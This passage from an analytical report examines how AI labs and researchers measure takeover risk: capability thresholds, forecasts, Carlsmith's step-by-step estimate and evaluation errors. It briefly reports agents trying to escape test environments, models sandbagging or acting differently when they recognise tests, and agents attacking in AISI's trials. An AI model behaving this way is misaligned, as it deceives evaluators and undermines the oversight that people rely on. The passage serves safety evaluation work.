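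OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. This is the more cautious way to use a threshold, because it requires evidence that a model is below the threshold before anyone treats the model as safe.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the level in terms of "many well-protected systems", and both "many" and "well-protected" are matters of judgement. Irregular's more cautious assessment of Astra could be consistent with OpenAI's, because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened.

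In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI seems not to have published a new version by the start of December.

### Drawing the line for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research matters for takeover because AI that improves AI could speed up the development of every other dangerous ability. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation and seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

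In the policy's example of doubling the speed of progress, companies in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled in speed if one year brings that gain. Making every researcher twice as productive might not achieve this, because research also depends on things like computing power.

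Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define. This explanation is plausible, but a company that can redefine a threshold as its models approach it has a lot of freedom to decide when it has been met.

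In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

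Anthropic does not automatically stop development when a model crosses the threshold. It must get an outside review if it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on such a model. It promises to delay development only in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It reasons that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers might set the pace.

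Companies mostly decide for themselves whether their models have reached a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group of experts makes recommendations and management decides. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, GovAI welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but it worries that competitors will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

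### Thresholds for groups of agents

None of the three frameworks specifies a number of agents or a level of group ability that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings could cover a group, since it refers to "systems" in the plural. But it does not require anyone to test how a group's abilities change with its size.

OpenAI has begun to use groups of agents in its safety tests. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the live internet, break out of their test environments, or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. These tests address the July failures quite directly. They check whether OpenAI's barriers hold, but don't establish how many agents would be too many if the barriers failed.

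OpenAI's newest proposal would not fill this gap either. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI suggests basing these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

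A limit based on perplexity does not depend on a list of dangerous tasks, which might leave something out. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or 10,000, so the limit would need to be combined with other tests to cover groups.

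### Expert forecasts

Forecasters can consider evidence that no test covers, such as how much companies are about to spend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation, and reasoning about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. They also commissioned professional forecasters to predict when AI systems would score highly on such tests. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability.

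Events so far fit the early part of that range. AI models began completing AISI's expert-level hacking tasks in 2025, and the strongest results on replication and persuasion came in 2026. The forecasters had different tests in mind, so these results support the general range but can't show which individual forecasts were right.

Experts have recently tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve at hacking. AISI, for instance, expected a model to solve Zero Energy later than one did, and expected cyber time horizons to grow more slowly than they have. Predictions that fail dramatically get more attention than those that come true, so these examples don't prove that experts always underestimate progress. But they are a good reason not to be reassured when an expert says an ability is a year away.

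Forecasts of takeover itself are much harder to check. Suppose one person gives it a 5% chance this decade and another gives it 0.1%. If no takeover happens, both will look right, because they gave that outcome chances of 95% and 99.9%. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes on elections or hacking tests, but they get no such feedback about takeover.

### Multiplying probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

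| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, act as agents and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
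| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the risk at about 5% and later raised it to over 10%. The sixth step of his argument is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be, so leaving it out of his original estimate gives a 5.4% chance of something like a takeover. The abilities described in earlier sections matter most for the fifth step, where he gave a 40% chance that systems already causing enormous damage would go on to disempower humanity.

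Small disagreements about the probability of each step compound in such a calculation. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises the result from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 2%. Few people could say confidently whether a step has a 40% or a 50% chance.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that multiplication like this often misleads, and calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Almost anything looks unlikely if one divides it into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability. In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver divided the race for the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and concluded that he had about a 2% chance of winning. Trump won, and surviving the early stages was a sign that he would survive the later ones.

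AI abilities could also be correlated, so that having one makes the others more likely. If a takeover needs five abilities and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 3% if they are independent (0.5^5) and 50% if they always occur together. If the first has a 50% chance and each success raises the chance of the next to 80%, the chance of all five is about 20% (0.5 × 0.8^4).

The abilities needed for a takeover are probably partly linked. In the Fudan experiments, the ability to replicate seemed to come with general ability, but Astra got better at exploiting flaws while hardly improving at evading detection.

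Carlsmith's probability for each step is conditional on the earlier steps, so he did not assume the steps were independent. His estimates could still be wrong because people find it hard to think conditionally. To estimate the fifth step properly, he had to imagine that AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then ask how capable they must be and how badly people must have handled them.

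A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. If there were four independent routes to a takeover, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 19% (1 − 0.95^4). If all four succeeded or failed together, it would be 5%. This kind of correlation makes success less likely when it is between alternative routes, but more likely when it is between the steps of a single plan.

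Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate helps people find out what they disagree about, even though it doesn't measure the risk. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy and someone who thinks defenders will always win may both put the risk at 1%, but different evidence should worry them. RAND's researchers, who doubted that estimating the probability of extinction would help policymakers, therefore seem too pessimistic about the method.

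### Sources of error

Weak elicitation, or failing to get a model to show what it can do, is one error that makes models look weaker than they are. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. But a criminal or a rogue agent would have months to find a better method, while testers often have weeks.

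Saturated benchmarks also lead people to underestimate models, because a test can't show that one model is far better than another if both solve every task. People will probably also underestimate groups of agents if they test small groups and deploy large ones, since *Ecology of AI Agents* shows how a group could become self-sustaining above a size that nobody has tested. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly with scale.

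Results from easy test environments, such as Palisade's servers and AISI's undefended cyber ranges, overestimate what the same agents could do to a well-defended company.

These errors point in different directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. A test could underestimate a model's hacking ability by 10% and overestimate its ability to remain undetected by a factor of ten. Testers need to estimate the size of each error, for instance by repeating a test with defenders present.

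A test result from January may overstate the risk by June if companies have repaired the weaknesses the agents used, or understate it if companies have since given AI agents access to more systems. The meaning of a threshold can also change. If security improves everywhere, a system that counted as well protected last year may not count this year, and the same model could fall below a level it had reached.

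### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5. Models have improved greatly since then, so they may now be better at this than the people in the study were.

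A model that suspects it is being tested can skew the results in either direction. Testers will underestimate its ability if it deliberately does badly to avoid restrictions, and its propensity for harm if it behaves well because it thinks somebody is watching. But a model may also behave more harmfully in a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, some agents may have attacked partly because they thought the targets were not real. Testers who saw only simulated attacks like these could overestimate how often the model would attack a target it knew was real.

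Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Testers can make simulations more realistic, but a highly realistic takeover test would need convincing companies, officials and police for weeks. They could also study transcripts of real use, where there is no test to recognise, but these show only how agents behave in situations that have already occurred.

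### Uncertainty about ability and about propensity

One success is often enough to show that an agent has an ability. If it takes over a network once, it can take over a similar network. A hundred failures are weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have used a poor method. Better methods and more attempts gradually reduce this uncertainty.

Propensity is harder to measure because it depends on the situation. Astra showed restraint in OpenAI's test but carried out attacks in AISI's, and averaging those results would not give a rate of misbehaviour that applies to all situations.

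Even in one situation, testers need many runs to show that misbehaviour is rare. If an agent behaves well in all of n independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be 0.3%, and a company that then ran the agent a million times in the same situation could see 3,000 incidents. To be confident that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million clean runs.

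As models become more capable, developers have to rely more on this harder kind of evidence. In its policy, Anthropic expects a developer's first arguments that catastrophic sabotage is unlikely to rest mainly on what its models can't do. Once that is no longer convincing, the developer would need some combination of monitoring, restricted access, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive or sabotage people. OpenAI likewise wants the criteria for its first proposed limit to focus on whether people can monitor a model, and it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.
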